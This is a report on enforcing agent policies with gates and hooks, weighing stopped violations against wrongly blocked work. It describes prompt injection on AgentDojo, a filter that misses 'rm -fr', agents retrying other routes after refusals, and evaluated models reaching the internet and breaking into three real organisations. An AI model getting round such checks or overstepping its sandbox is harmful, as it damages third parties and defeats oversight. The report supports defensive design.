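The result for GPT-5.2 supports the unreplicated result from Reddy and colleagues. Two teams using different mechanisms and different simulated customers found that enforcement raised the same model's success by 10 to 15 points.

Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE, but blocking can't explain this. FORGE refused a call from Gemini on only two of the 50 tasks, and Gemini's success rose on those two. On the other 48, pass^4 fell from 79.2% to 70.8% without any refusals, which shows how much the measure can move by chance. For GPT-5.2, pass^4 rose by 12.9 points on the 31 tasks without a refusal, which accounts for about 8 of the 28 points it gained overall. The other 20 came from the 19 tasks with refusals, where pass^4 rose from 5.3% to 57.9%.

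Agents usually recovered from a refusal. FORGE refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68 (76%). Palumbo and colleagues classify the refused calls as attempted violations but, unlike Reddy and colleagues, do not compare them with reference solutions, so their results don't give FORGE's precision. If one of their rules misstates the policy, the legitimate calls it blocks would count as prevented violations.

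At the retail shop, mean success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. This fits the retail control above, since these tools already refuse many forbidden calls. But the success rate doesn't reflect every violation that FORGE prevented. Palumbo and colleagues searched the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE for violations that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before verifying who the customer was, which the shop's policy forbids, and 13 of those runs received full marks. An operator who needs to know whether a mechanism stops violations therefore has to count them rather than rely on task completion.

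The checks took a median of less than a millisecond per decision. Across both domains, run time per task rose by less than 7% and model costs by less than 4%.

Even a correct refusal adds time and expense when the agent has to go back and do a step it skipped. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on a system of five cooperating agents that look for side effects of drugs. One agent must get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Every run reached the right answer in both conditions. But each refused agent had to request approval and repeat its query, and mean run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and mean cost per run from 5.9 to 7.1 US cents.

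### Stopping attacks at the expense of ordinary work

The airline's policy defined in advance what was forbidden, and the database or the conversation usually showed whether a call complied. Enforcement interferes more with legitimate work when the forbidden actions look much like the legitimate ones. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page, and an agent that reads it may carry them out as if they came from the user.

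Palumbo and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each defence five times on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. As a simple defence, the harness for every agent in the table below repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

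| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE checks each action against the user's request | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE blocks consequential actions after untrusted content | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The last policy, from a system called FIDES, labels everything the agent has read as trusted or untrusted. Once untrusted content is in the agent's context, the policy blocks any action with consequences. An agent that has read a stranger's email can't pay the user's rent, even if the user gave the amount and the account. Palumbo and colleagues wrote the other FORGE policy to be more selective. It checks whether the user requested this type of action, and whether the recipient or target comes from the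 user's request or another trusted source. The agent can still pay the rent, but not into an account it found in the email.

Both FORGE policies cut the attack success rate below 1%. The benchmark counted some attempts that FORGE had blocked as successes. Without these, the rate was 0.3% for the stricter policy and 0.2% for the other. In the remaining attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE could not stop because it checks actions, not text.

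Enforcement mainly hurt users who were not under attack. The less blunt policy cut the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points, and the stricter one cut it by 50. In the 485 runs without an attack, FORGE refused at least one action in 151 runs under the less blunt policy, and the agent completed the task in 36 of these (24%). Under the stricter policy, FORGE refused at least one action in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 (3%). Airline agents, by contrast, recovered from refusals in 76% of runs. A likely reason is that a forbidden cancellation usually isn't part of the correct solution, whereas many of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo needed the action that FORGE refused.

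Whether an operator should accept this trade depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. Completing a quarter fewer tasks might be justified for an agent that can transfer money, but probably not for one that drafts replies for a person to send. The table also shows that choosing the permitted tools in advance prevented most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, while lowering ordinary success by only about 10 points. Repeating the user's request only adds text, yet without any other defence it reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised ordinary success from 79.0% to 83.7%. But one attack in seven still succeeded, which is too many for an agent with access to a bank account.

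GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models may resist more attacks without enforcement. Enforcement would then have less benefit, but an unchanged policy would still block legitimate actions.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

When a mechanism refuses an action, the harness can return either a bare error or an explanation of which requirement the agent broke and how to comply. Zheng and colleagues measured the difference with ActPlane, which works inside the operating system. For each of 38 rules from their survey of context files, an agent wrote five realistic work sessions, three leading up to a violation and two staying within the rule. This gave 114 violation cases and 76 compliant ones. The researchers replayed each session to a second agent, let it continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. A violation case counted as correct if the agent ended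 up complying, and a compliant case if the agent could finish without wrongful interference.

| | Full ActPlane, with explanations | ActPlane with bare denials |
|---|---|---|
| Violation cases that ended in compliance | 86 of 114 | 27 of 114 |
| Compliant cases with wrongful interference | 18 of 76 | 1 of 76 |

The two versions detected almost the same share of violations, 77.2% and 75.4%, so they differ mainly in what the agent did afterwards. It complied in 98% of detected cases when given an explanation, compared with 31% after a bare denial. An agent told only that a command failed may assume something is broken and try another way to do the same thing, but with an explanation such as "run the tests before committing", it knows how to comply.

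The explanations also came with more wrongful interference. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 cases to rules that the translating agent had written too broadly. But both versions used the same rules, so their breadth alone can't explain why bare denials interfered only once. One possible reason is that many of ActPlane's rules only send the agent a message. A wrong message can lead an agent that was already complying to do something unnecessary, while the same rule without a useful explanation has little effect, helpful or harmful.

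These numbers call for some caution because Zheng and colleagues built the system they tested, and the judging model could see whether each case was a violation and what feedback the agent had received. This information might have led the judge to credit explained refusals too readily. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 50 random verdicts by hand, along with those the judge had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them. The difference between 86 and 27 is also too large for a moderate bias in the judge to explain.

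The finding is also relevant to the airline results. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the reason their gates return with each refusal. To separate the effect of the reason from that of the refusal, the airline tasks would have to be rerun with gates that return only "rejected". Either way, it makes sense for operators to include a sentence that names the broken requirement and the next permitted step, since it takes almost no effort to add and the refusal still holds if the agent ignores it.

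ActPlane's results also show that a check at the tool call can miss many violations. Some of the 114 violations happened inside a script the agent had written earlier or behind a command that looked harmless. A filter that compared tool calls with fixed patterns led to compliance in only 38 of the 114 cases, and it wrongly interfered in 28 of the 76 compliant cases. It found almost none of the violations behind harmless-looking commands. A mechanism in the operating system can catch these because it monitors what the command actually does.

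In another test, a model wrote a separate policy for each of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, using only the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in roughly 40 (16%) of the tasks that the agent had done safely without it, or about one safe task for every two harmful actions it stopped. That could be acceptable for tasks designed to lead to harm, but safe tasks are far more common in everyday work, so wrongful interventions would soon outnumber useful ones.

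### Blocking a step or ending the run

An agent that keeps breaking a rule may need more than another refusal. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared two responses on artificial tasks in which an agent had to call arithmetic tools in a prescribed order, with branches and loops. They measured compliance as a weighted share of the requirements that a run met:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken requirements / total weight of all requirements)

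About 73% of the weight was on the order and number of the calls. Seven open-weight models each did 360 runs without enforcement and 360 under each of two forms of enforcement. Under "block-and-warn", the harness refused a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the harness ended the run after three violations of the same requirement.

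Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Averaged over all seven, it rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Agents rarely insisted on a refused call, so a block that they could override by repeating themselves was usually enough. With soft-block the average was 0.75, slightly lower than with no enforcement at all. It did worse than block-and-warn for six of the seven models, and three complied less with it than under either other condition. (The researchers' text says four, but their table shows three.)

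The scores under soft-block are low partly because a run that ends early never reaches the later steps, and the measure counts those missing steps as broken requirements. But ending early would also cause real problems in many jobs. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the airline's harness ends a conversation after the cancellation and before the refund, the customer has neither a flight nor the money. Claude Code's limit on refusals avoids some of this by handing the session to the user if one is present.

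Two models that already complied well did slightly worse under block-and-warn. Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 0.87 to 0.83, and Qwen3.5-397B from 0.91 to 0.90. Elkoussy and Perez have no firm explanation for the drops. If the differences are real, an interruption can disturb an agent that would have corrected itself. An operator who moves to a stronger model should therefore test whether the gates still help.

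Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a more selective way to interrupt. They argue that benchmarks, and the companies that use agents, reward completion so strongly that agents proceed without the information or authority they need. Some graders give the same score of zero to an agent that stops to ask and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Their alternative is a pause that holds back only the next action and names what is missing. What should happen next depends on the gap:

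- If a required detail is missing, such as which Sarah should receive a bonus, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent can't confirm the current state, such as whether an earlier payment went through, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if the check fails.
- If the action makes a binding commitment that the user hasn't approved, the agent states the consequences and asks for approval.

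The operation's own requirements trigger the pause, so it doesn't depend on how confident the model is. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability in scenarios where the agent was authorised to act was 75% to 92%. They describe the balance between the two as adjustable, but even at the better end of both ranges, about one hazardous action in eleven goes unblocked and some legitimate work is lost. Test scenarios also can't measure how patient real users would be with the questions.

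### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Unlike these experiments, a trial in medicine followed what wrongful blocks did to real people. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied an alert in hospital prescribing software. The alert appeared when clinicians ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who take warfarin, or the reverse. It was a near hard stop, meaning that clinicians couldn't simply click it away.

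The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the near hard stop alert or to a control group. The alert worked as intended, with clinicians refraining from reordering the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin.

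Four cases are too few to estimate how often such an alert does harm. The trial also measured what clinicians ordered rather than how many patients bled, so it can't show whether the alert did more harm than good overall. A count of stopped prescriptions would not have revealed the delays, and could have included each one as a success. The researchers found them by checking what happened to the patients afterwards. The airline could do the same by contacting a sample of the customers whose requests its gates refused, including those who gave up before the conversation ended.

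## Upkeep and complexity: keeping mechanisms working and removing those no longer needed

A mechanism can stop working even if nobody changes it, so whoever builds one has to maintain it for as long as the requirement lasts. For example, the airline's cancellation gate reads the fare class from the booking record. If the airline renames that field, or its software supplier adds a second cancellation tool, the gate may let every forbidden cancellation through without raising an error.

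### What a mechanism needs once it is running

Every mechanism needs an owner, a named person or team who receives complaints about it and has the authority to change it. The owner should also hear about policy changes before they take effect, so that they can update the mechanism on the same day.

The owner needs to test that the mechanism still fires. The airline can keep a dummy non-refundable booking and have a script try to cancel it every morning. A second, refundable dummy booking shows whether the check still allows legitimate cancellations. The test script should go through the same harness as the agent, because many faults occur between the harness and the check. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a guide for developers, warns that a developer may forget to mark the hook script as executable, or give a relative path that doesn't resolve when the hook runs. Sessions that are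 already running keep using the old hook after a developer corrects it.

The guide's sample hook blocks "rm -rf", a command that deletes a directory and everything in it. "rm -fr" does the same thing, but a filter written for the first spelling may miss it. A daily test that uses only the first spelling would still pass, so the owner should add a test case whenever someone finds a new way around the check.

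A log of refusals should record the call, the data the gate read, the reason it returned and what the agent did next. The owner needs this log to audit the gate and later to decide whether to remove it.

The owner also has to revisit the mechanism whenever the requirement, the tool, the model or the harness changes, and harnesses change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that some updates install themselves without asking the user. The paper also compares 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 coding tasks with the same model. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The project's automated checks missed every concrete drop in quality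 that the paper documents, because they tested the code and not how an agent behaved with it. An operator's tests can miss the same kind of problem if they call the gate's function directly.

Hooks take more work to maintain when a team uses several coding agents. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex each have their own event names, input formats and response formats, so a team that uses all three has to write three versions of every hook and keep them consistent.

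### How written rules age

Rules are easy to add, and developers keep adding them. *Agent READMEs* (2025) analysed the edit histories of agent context files and found that developers actively maintain them through substantive edits. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises the pattern across 2,303 such files as frequent small additions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the files keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions. Anthropic describes the same pattern in shared repositories, where every team adds its own instructions and nobody removes any. It recommends giving the file an owner, reviewing changes to it like code, and keeping it under 200 lines. One of its reasons is that agents follow instructions less reliably when the file is long, but McMillan found no such effect up to 500 lines.

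Other files are rarely edited after they are created. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 repositories. Of the files whose history they analysed, 40.4% had only one recorded modification. This may overstate the neglect, because the histories came from a dataset of changes proposed by AI agents, which would leave out many edits by people.

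Copies of a rule also diverge. Among the more popular repositories with instruction files, 42.2% had them in more than one format, usually to serve different agents. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections by hand and found different guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, an application for tracking location history, AGENTS.md prescribes Prettier for checking the format of JavaScript code, while CLAUDE.md prescribes Biome, a rival program. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but two developers using different agents could end up reformatting each other's work.

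An outdated rule usually does less damage than an outdated gate. The rule gives the agent more to read in every session and may lead it to waste time on a tool the project no longer uses, but the agent can also notice that the tool is gone and carry on. An outdated gate blocks the agent even if it notices the problem. However, the gate's refusals produce complaints and log entries, whereas an outdated rule can stay in a file for years without any sign of whether it still changes what agents do.

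### From recording to blocking

A new gate should start in record-only mode, logging the calls it would have refused but letting them through. Hooks make this easy because, according to Agentic Software Engineering, logging and blocking use the same data. The airline is no worse protected than it was without the gate. If an action is too dangerous to allow even for a week, the operator can run the check over old logs instead, or send the flagged calls to a person.

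Someone who knows the policy then audits the recorded refusals. A bad gate shows up quickly. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals, so a reviewer would have noticed the problem within the first five or so. Confirming that a gate is good takes longer. By the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no mistakes in 60 refusals can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. The reviewer should also check a sample of allowed calls for missed violations.

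If the audit goes well, the operator turns on blocking. Record-only mode can't show how an agent responds to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. It therefore makes sense to turn on blocking for a small share of the traffic first and watch for agents that repeat a refused call or give up.

The audit has to be repeated after each change of model, because the balance of benefit and harm shifts as agents improve. A mechanism rescues some runs that would have failed and breaks some that would have succeeded. Let s be the success rate without the mechanism, r the share of failing runs it rescues, and b the share of successful runs it breaks. The success rate then changes by

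(1 − s)r − sb

which is positive only if b/r < (1 − s)/s. *TransHarness* (2026) draws the consequence for strong agents: a change to the harness has to break fewer good runs for each bad one it rescues. The table shows the limit for a mechanism that rescues 20% of failing runs.

| Success without the mechanism | Runs rescued per 1,000 | Share of good runs it can break before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
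| 30% | 140 | 47% |
| 60% | 80 | 13% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% |

Experiments fit this arithmetic. In *HarnessX* (2026), a model revised the harnesses of other models. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the revisions raised success rates by 44 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, but by only 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An operator might accept a gate that leads to fewer completed tasks overall if it prevents a serious violation. But a gate that was worth having with last year's model may not be worth having now, and the operator can only find out by auditing it again.

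### When the check itself breaks

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection to the database. The harness then either allows the action (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

Failing open suits a hook that checks code style before every edit. If the script crashed and blocked all edits, a whole team would have to stop work, even though a reviewer can easily correct style errors later. Failing closed suits a gate that checks whether a database is in production before an agent deletes it. If the gate can't retrieve the list of production databases, the deletion can wait an hour, but a wrong deletion may be permanent.

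For cases in between, the operator can compare costs. Let v be the share of calls that are forbidden, H the harm from letting one through, and B the cost of holding up a legitimate call. Failing closed is cheaper if

vH > (1 − v)B

Suppose 1% of cancellation calls are forbidden and each legitimate call held up costs the airline £2 of a clerk's time. Failing closed is then cheaper if a wrong cancellation costs more than £198.

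The comparison leaves out how long the fault lasts. A check that fails closed stops work, and somebody complains within minutes. If it fails open, everything appears normal, so the operator needs both the daily test and an alarm for errors in the check.

Agentic Software Engineering warns that a coding agent continues if a hook returns an error, times out or hits a network fault. The guide concludes that hooks are not really suitable for mandatory enforcement, whereas Anthropic recommends hooks and permissions for things that must never happen. The guide is right about broken scripts, but it goes too far in calling hooks "not deterministic", because a working script with fixed logic returns the same result for the same input. In Claude Code, a hook refuses a call by exiting with code 2, so its author can make the script catch its own errors and return that code. That doesn't help if the script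 never starts or runs out of time. For the most serious actions, the check should therefore be inside the tool or at the service that carries out the action, where a crash can stop the action along with the check.

Computer security has long favoured failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out at all times but lets people inside leave in an emergency. Similarly, a broken gate could block deletions but still let the agent read data.

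### A barrier that was never there

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated computer networks, some of which an outside company, Irregular, provides. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic told them so in the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. In six runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

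Neither company knew the connection was open. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. It had begun a review of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses on its public models. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. It also writes that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

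Part of that validation could work like the airline's dummy booking. Before each run, a script inside the test machine would try to load an outside web page, and the harness would not start if the page loaded. Looking for damage afterwards is much less likely to reveal a missing barrier, because only six of the 141,006 runs led to an incident.

The false statement in the prompt made the missing barrier more dangerous, because the models mistook real systems for parts of the simulation. Anthropic thinks that telling the models they had internet access might have changed their behavior. If an operator describes a mechanism to an agent, the harness should generate the description from a test of the mechanism, so that the description can't differ from how the mechanism works.

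Anthropic judges the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. At the time, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Why more mechanisms can mean less safety

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "economy of mechanism", favours simple designs because they are easier to test and validate. This is a reason to hesitate before adding another layer after a failure. Testing matters more for protective code than for other code, because ordinary use rarely reveals faults in protective code. Passengers complain when they can't book a flight, but not that the airline would have allowed a forbidden cancellation.

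Testing gets harder as mechanisms accumulate because they can interact. Five gates form 10 pairs that might interact, and 20 gates form 190. Hooks for the same event run in parallel and independently of each other. Suppose that one of the airline's gates keeps a conversation open until the agent has issued the refund, and another holds refunds over £500 until a clerk approves them. Each gate is sensible on its own, but if a customer is due a £600 refund after the clerks have gone home, the agent can't issue the refund or end the conversation.

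Wrongful refusals also add up across gates. If five gates each independently refuse 1% of legitimate requests, together they refuse 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Some gates bring no benefit to offset these refusals, such as those at the simulated retail shop, where the tools already refused forbidden calls.

A further argument concerns the people who rely on the layers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons:

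- common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several layers at once
- social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others
- overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take greater risks

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported the first two reasons but not overcompensation. Such a simulation shows that an argument is coherent, but it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs at real sites.

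Not all of this applies to software. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) draws on Sagan's analysis to say that guards, unlike redundant technical parts, affect each other's performance. Adding a second software gate doesn't make the first check less thoroughly, but the first gate's owner might then put off repairs, and a human approver might read a command less closely after a model has reviewed it.

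The case for several layers is that one can catch what another misses. Sagan's paper concedes that even unreliable components can quickly make a system more reliable if they are independent and work in parallel, according to a summary quoted in Institutional Investor. If independent checks each miss 10% of violations, two together miss only 1%, and three miss 0.1%.

Independence between checks is hard to achieve. Suppose all the checks read the same booking record, which is out of date in 5% of forbidden cases. Each check might still miss 10% of forbidden cases overall, but two together would miss about 5.3%, and a third would only reduce this to 5.0%.

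Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is one of the few to measure how well people catch what a reviewing model misses. The model, auto mode, missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers did worse on these than on the other dangerous commands. They caught only six, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's.

A second layer is therefore most useful when it uses different information or acts in a different place. The airline would gain little from a second gate that reads the same fare field. Holding each cancelled seat until midnight would help even when the record is wrong, if someone notices the mistake in time.

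### Parts that better models made unnecessary

Some parts of a harness compensate for a model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its perceived context limit. Anthropic's engineers therefore had the harness periodically clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover, which added delay and cost. The tendency had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

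In an engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic describes how one of its engineers looked for other parts of the harness to remove. He first cut it back radically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed the harness to divide its work into "sprints" of one feature each. He kept the planner, a separate agent that expands the user's request into a specification, because without it the builder produced applications with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator, an agent that tests the application, but ran it at the end instead of after every sprint. The evaluator still caught real gaps in work at the edge of the model's ability, but was unnecessary on easier tasks.

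These findings rest on one engineer's judgement of a few builds. A single run of the simplified harness, which produced a music program, took about four hours and cost $124, so repeated trials would have been expensive. Removing one part at a time can also give misleading results, because two parts that back each other up will each look unnecessary while the other is present. Removing both on that evidence would cause problems that neither removal caused alone, so the remaining parts need testing again after each removal.

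Other studies suggest that much of a harness uses tokens without improving results. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that releases in which developers deleted more code tended to use fewer tokens, though this is only a correlation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison of three commercial-grade harnesses on the same tasks. The tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference in success rates was clearly more than chance.

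All of these parts were meant to help the agent do better work. A gate that blocks forbidden cancellations instead compensates for a tool that allows them, and the tool will still allow them however good the model is.

Better models can also weaken a protection. According to Anthropic, giving an agent a narrowly limited access token means making an assumption about what the agent can't do with it, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The company therefore keeps credentials outside the agent's sandbox. A new model is a reason to check which mechanisms need strengthening, as well as which can be removed.

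### The interlocks that hid a software fault

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how this happened.

The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software to keep patients safe. The two machines shared some program code. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Because the error had injured nobody on the Therac-20, people recognised it there only after the Therac-25 accidents.

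The older machine's good record thus depended on the software and the interlocks together, and was little evidence of how the software would perform alone. AECL's 1983 safety analysis nevertheless left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. When the hospital in Tyler reported its first overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

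Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on a single cause, and also criticise the software's development and the company's handling of reports. The remedy they describe included restoring hardware protection with a new circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whatever the software does. Decades later, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive, which makes them less independent than they appear.

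An operator can repeat AECL's mistake with a gate. If the airline has seen no forbidden cancellations for a year, its agent may have stopped attempting them, or the gate may be refusing one every week. The bookings look the same in both cases, so the operator can only tell which is true from the log of refusals.

### Counting before removing

Before removing a mechanism, the operator should count how often it still fires. If it often stops real violations, the operator should keep it, however capable the new model is. Even GPT-5.2 attempted calls that the simulated airline's gates refused. If most refusals are wrong, the operator should repair or remove the gate without waiting for a better model.

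A count of zero is harder to interpret, because the gate may be broken or customers may have made no forbidden requests. The daily test will show whether the gate works, but the operator also has to count the forbidden requests. Suppose customers asked for 3,000 forbidden cancellations and the agent never attempted one. By the rule of three, its true rate of attempts is probably below one in 1,000. If the airline expects 20,000 such requests a year, removing the gate could still mean up to 20 wrong cancellations in that time. A gate that costs almost nothing to run and never wrongly refuses a request would probably be worth keeping, but an expensive second model that reviews every call might not be.

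Some mechanisms leave no record of the errors they prevent. For example, if the agent has no deletion tool, the log contains no refused deletions. To find out whether the restriction still matters, the operator can restore the tool in a test environment with dummy data and see how the agent uses it.

If the count supports removal and the actions the gate guards are reversible, the operator can return the gate to record-only mode for a few weeks to see what the agent does without it. If the actions are irreversible, the gate should keep blocking while the operator counts. When the operator deletes the gate, they should also delete its tests and any mention of it in the agent's instructions. Leveson and Turner advise recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes don't undo them by accident. For a gate, a short note could give the violation it was built to stop, the number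 of times it fired and the model in use when the operator removed it.

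## Deciding between a rule, a mechanism, both and neither

A mechanism prevents some harm, but the operator has to build it, maintain it and accept that it will wrongly block some actions. By roughly estimating all four, the operator can work out whether the mechanism is worth having before writing any code.

### The comparison in symbols

Suppose the agent already has a written rule and the operator is considering a mechanism as well. Over T months, the mechanism pays for itself if

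T·N·p·(1 − q)·L > C + T·M + T·N·(1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that the mechanism prevents, and the right side is what it costs. The symbols mean the following:

- N: the number of occasions a month, meaning actions that the mechanism would check
- p: the share of those actions that break the requirement when the agent has only the rule
- q: the share of breaches that the mechanism misses
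- L: the average loss from one breach
- C: the cost of building the mechanism
- M: its upkeep per month
- f: the share of legitimate actions that it wrongly blocks
- B: the cost of each wrongful block

For the airline's cancellation gate, p is the share of the agent's cancellation calls that are forbidden. This is much lower than the agent's failure rate when a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation. If 2% of requests are for forbidden cancellations and the agent wrongly grants 10% of these, about 0.2% of its calls are forbidden. An operator who entered 10% for p would overstate the gate's benefit by a factor of about 50.

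The operator pays C only once, so the time needed to recover it is

C / (N·p·(1 − q)·L − M − N·(1 − p)·f·B)

If the part in brackets is zero or negative, the mechanism never pays.

### Three invented cases

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| | Automatic formatting | Credential that can't delete production data | Model that polices tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a month (N) | 2,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
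| Breach rate (p) | 5% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Loss per breach (L) | $0.50 | $500,000 | $2 |
| Breaches missed (q) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Wrongful blocks (f) | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Cost of each wrongful block (B) | none | $50 | $1 |
| Building cost (C) | $100 | $2,000 | not needed for the result |
| Upkeep a month (M) | $5 | $200 | not needed for the result |
| **Harm prevented a month** | $50 | $10,000 | $140 |
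| **Cost of wrongful blocks a month** | $0 | $200 | $147 |
| **Time to recover the building cost** | 2.2 months | about a week | never |

A formatter is a program that rewrites code into a team's standard layout. If the harness runs it after every edit, it can't wrongly block an edit, because it doesn't block any. It saves the team $45 a month after upkeep, so the team recovers the $100 in about 2.2 months.

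In the second case, the operator replaces an agent's unrestricted credential with one that can't delete production data. With the old credential, the agent would have deleted data in one of every 10,000 uses, or about once in four years. At $500,000 each, these deletions would cost an average of about $10,000 a month. The new credential would therefore save money even if it blocked almost every legitimate use, at a cost of $50 each. An operator who gets a result like this should ask whether the agent needs access to production at all.

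The third mechanism is a second model that reads an agent's messages to customers and holds back those it judges rude. It catches 70 of 100 rude messages a month, which saves $140. But it also holds back 147 polite ones, which cost $1 each, so it loses money even before the operator pays for the model. A more lenient setting might do better. If it caught only half of the rude messages but blocked just 1% of the polite ones, it would save $100 a month and lose $49 on blocked polite messages, leaving $51 to build and maintain the mechanism.

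### How precise a gate has to be

An operator who has run a gate in record-only mode can use a shorter version of the sum. Let π be the gate's precision. Each right refusal saves L and each wrong one costs B, so the refusals do more good than harm if

πL > (1 − π)B, which means π > B / (L + B)

The tone-policing model makes 70 correct refusals and 147 wrong ones, so its precision is 32%. If a breach costs $2 and a wrongful block costs $1, its precision would have to exceed 33% for the refusals to save more than they cost.

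By the same condition, a gate is worthwhile only if L/B exceeds the number of wrong refusals divided by the number of right ones. The baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues audited made 2 right refusals and 40 wrong ones, so a breach would have to do more than 20 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That is implausible for baggage, where a breach might mean one bag carried at the wrong price and a wrongful block one customer who can't add a bag. Their gate against changing unread records made 70 right refusals and 20 wrong ones, so a breach has to do only 0.29 times as much harm as a wrongful block, which is usually just an extra lookup.

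A ratio based on only two right refusals is imprecise. If another audit found 4 right refusals in 42, the baggage gate would break even at 9.5 instead of 20. Refusals can also outnumber the breaches prevented, because an agent may try the same forbidden call several times. In the full airline test, the gates refused 132 calls in 83 runs. An operator should count repeated attempts at the same call as one.

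Precision also falls when the agent improves. If a better agent writes half as many rude messages, the unchanged tone-policing model catches 35 of them a month and wrongly blocks about 148 acceptable messages. Its precision drops from 32% to 19%.

### Where the sum fails

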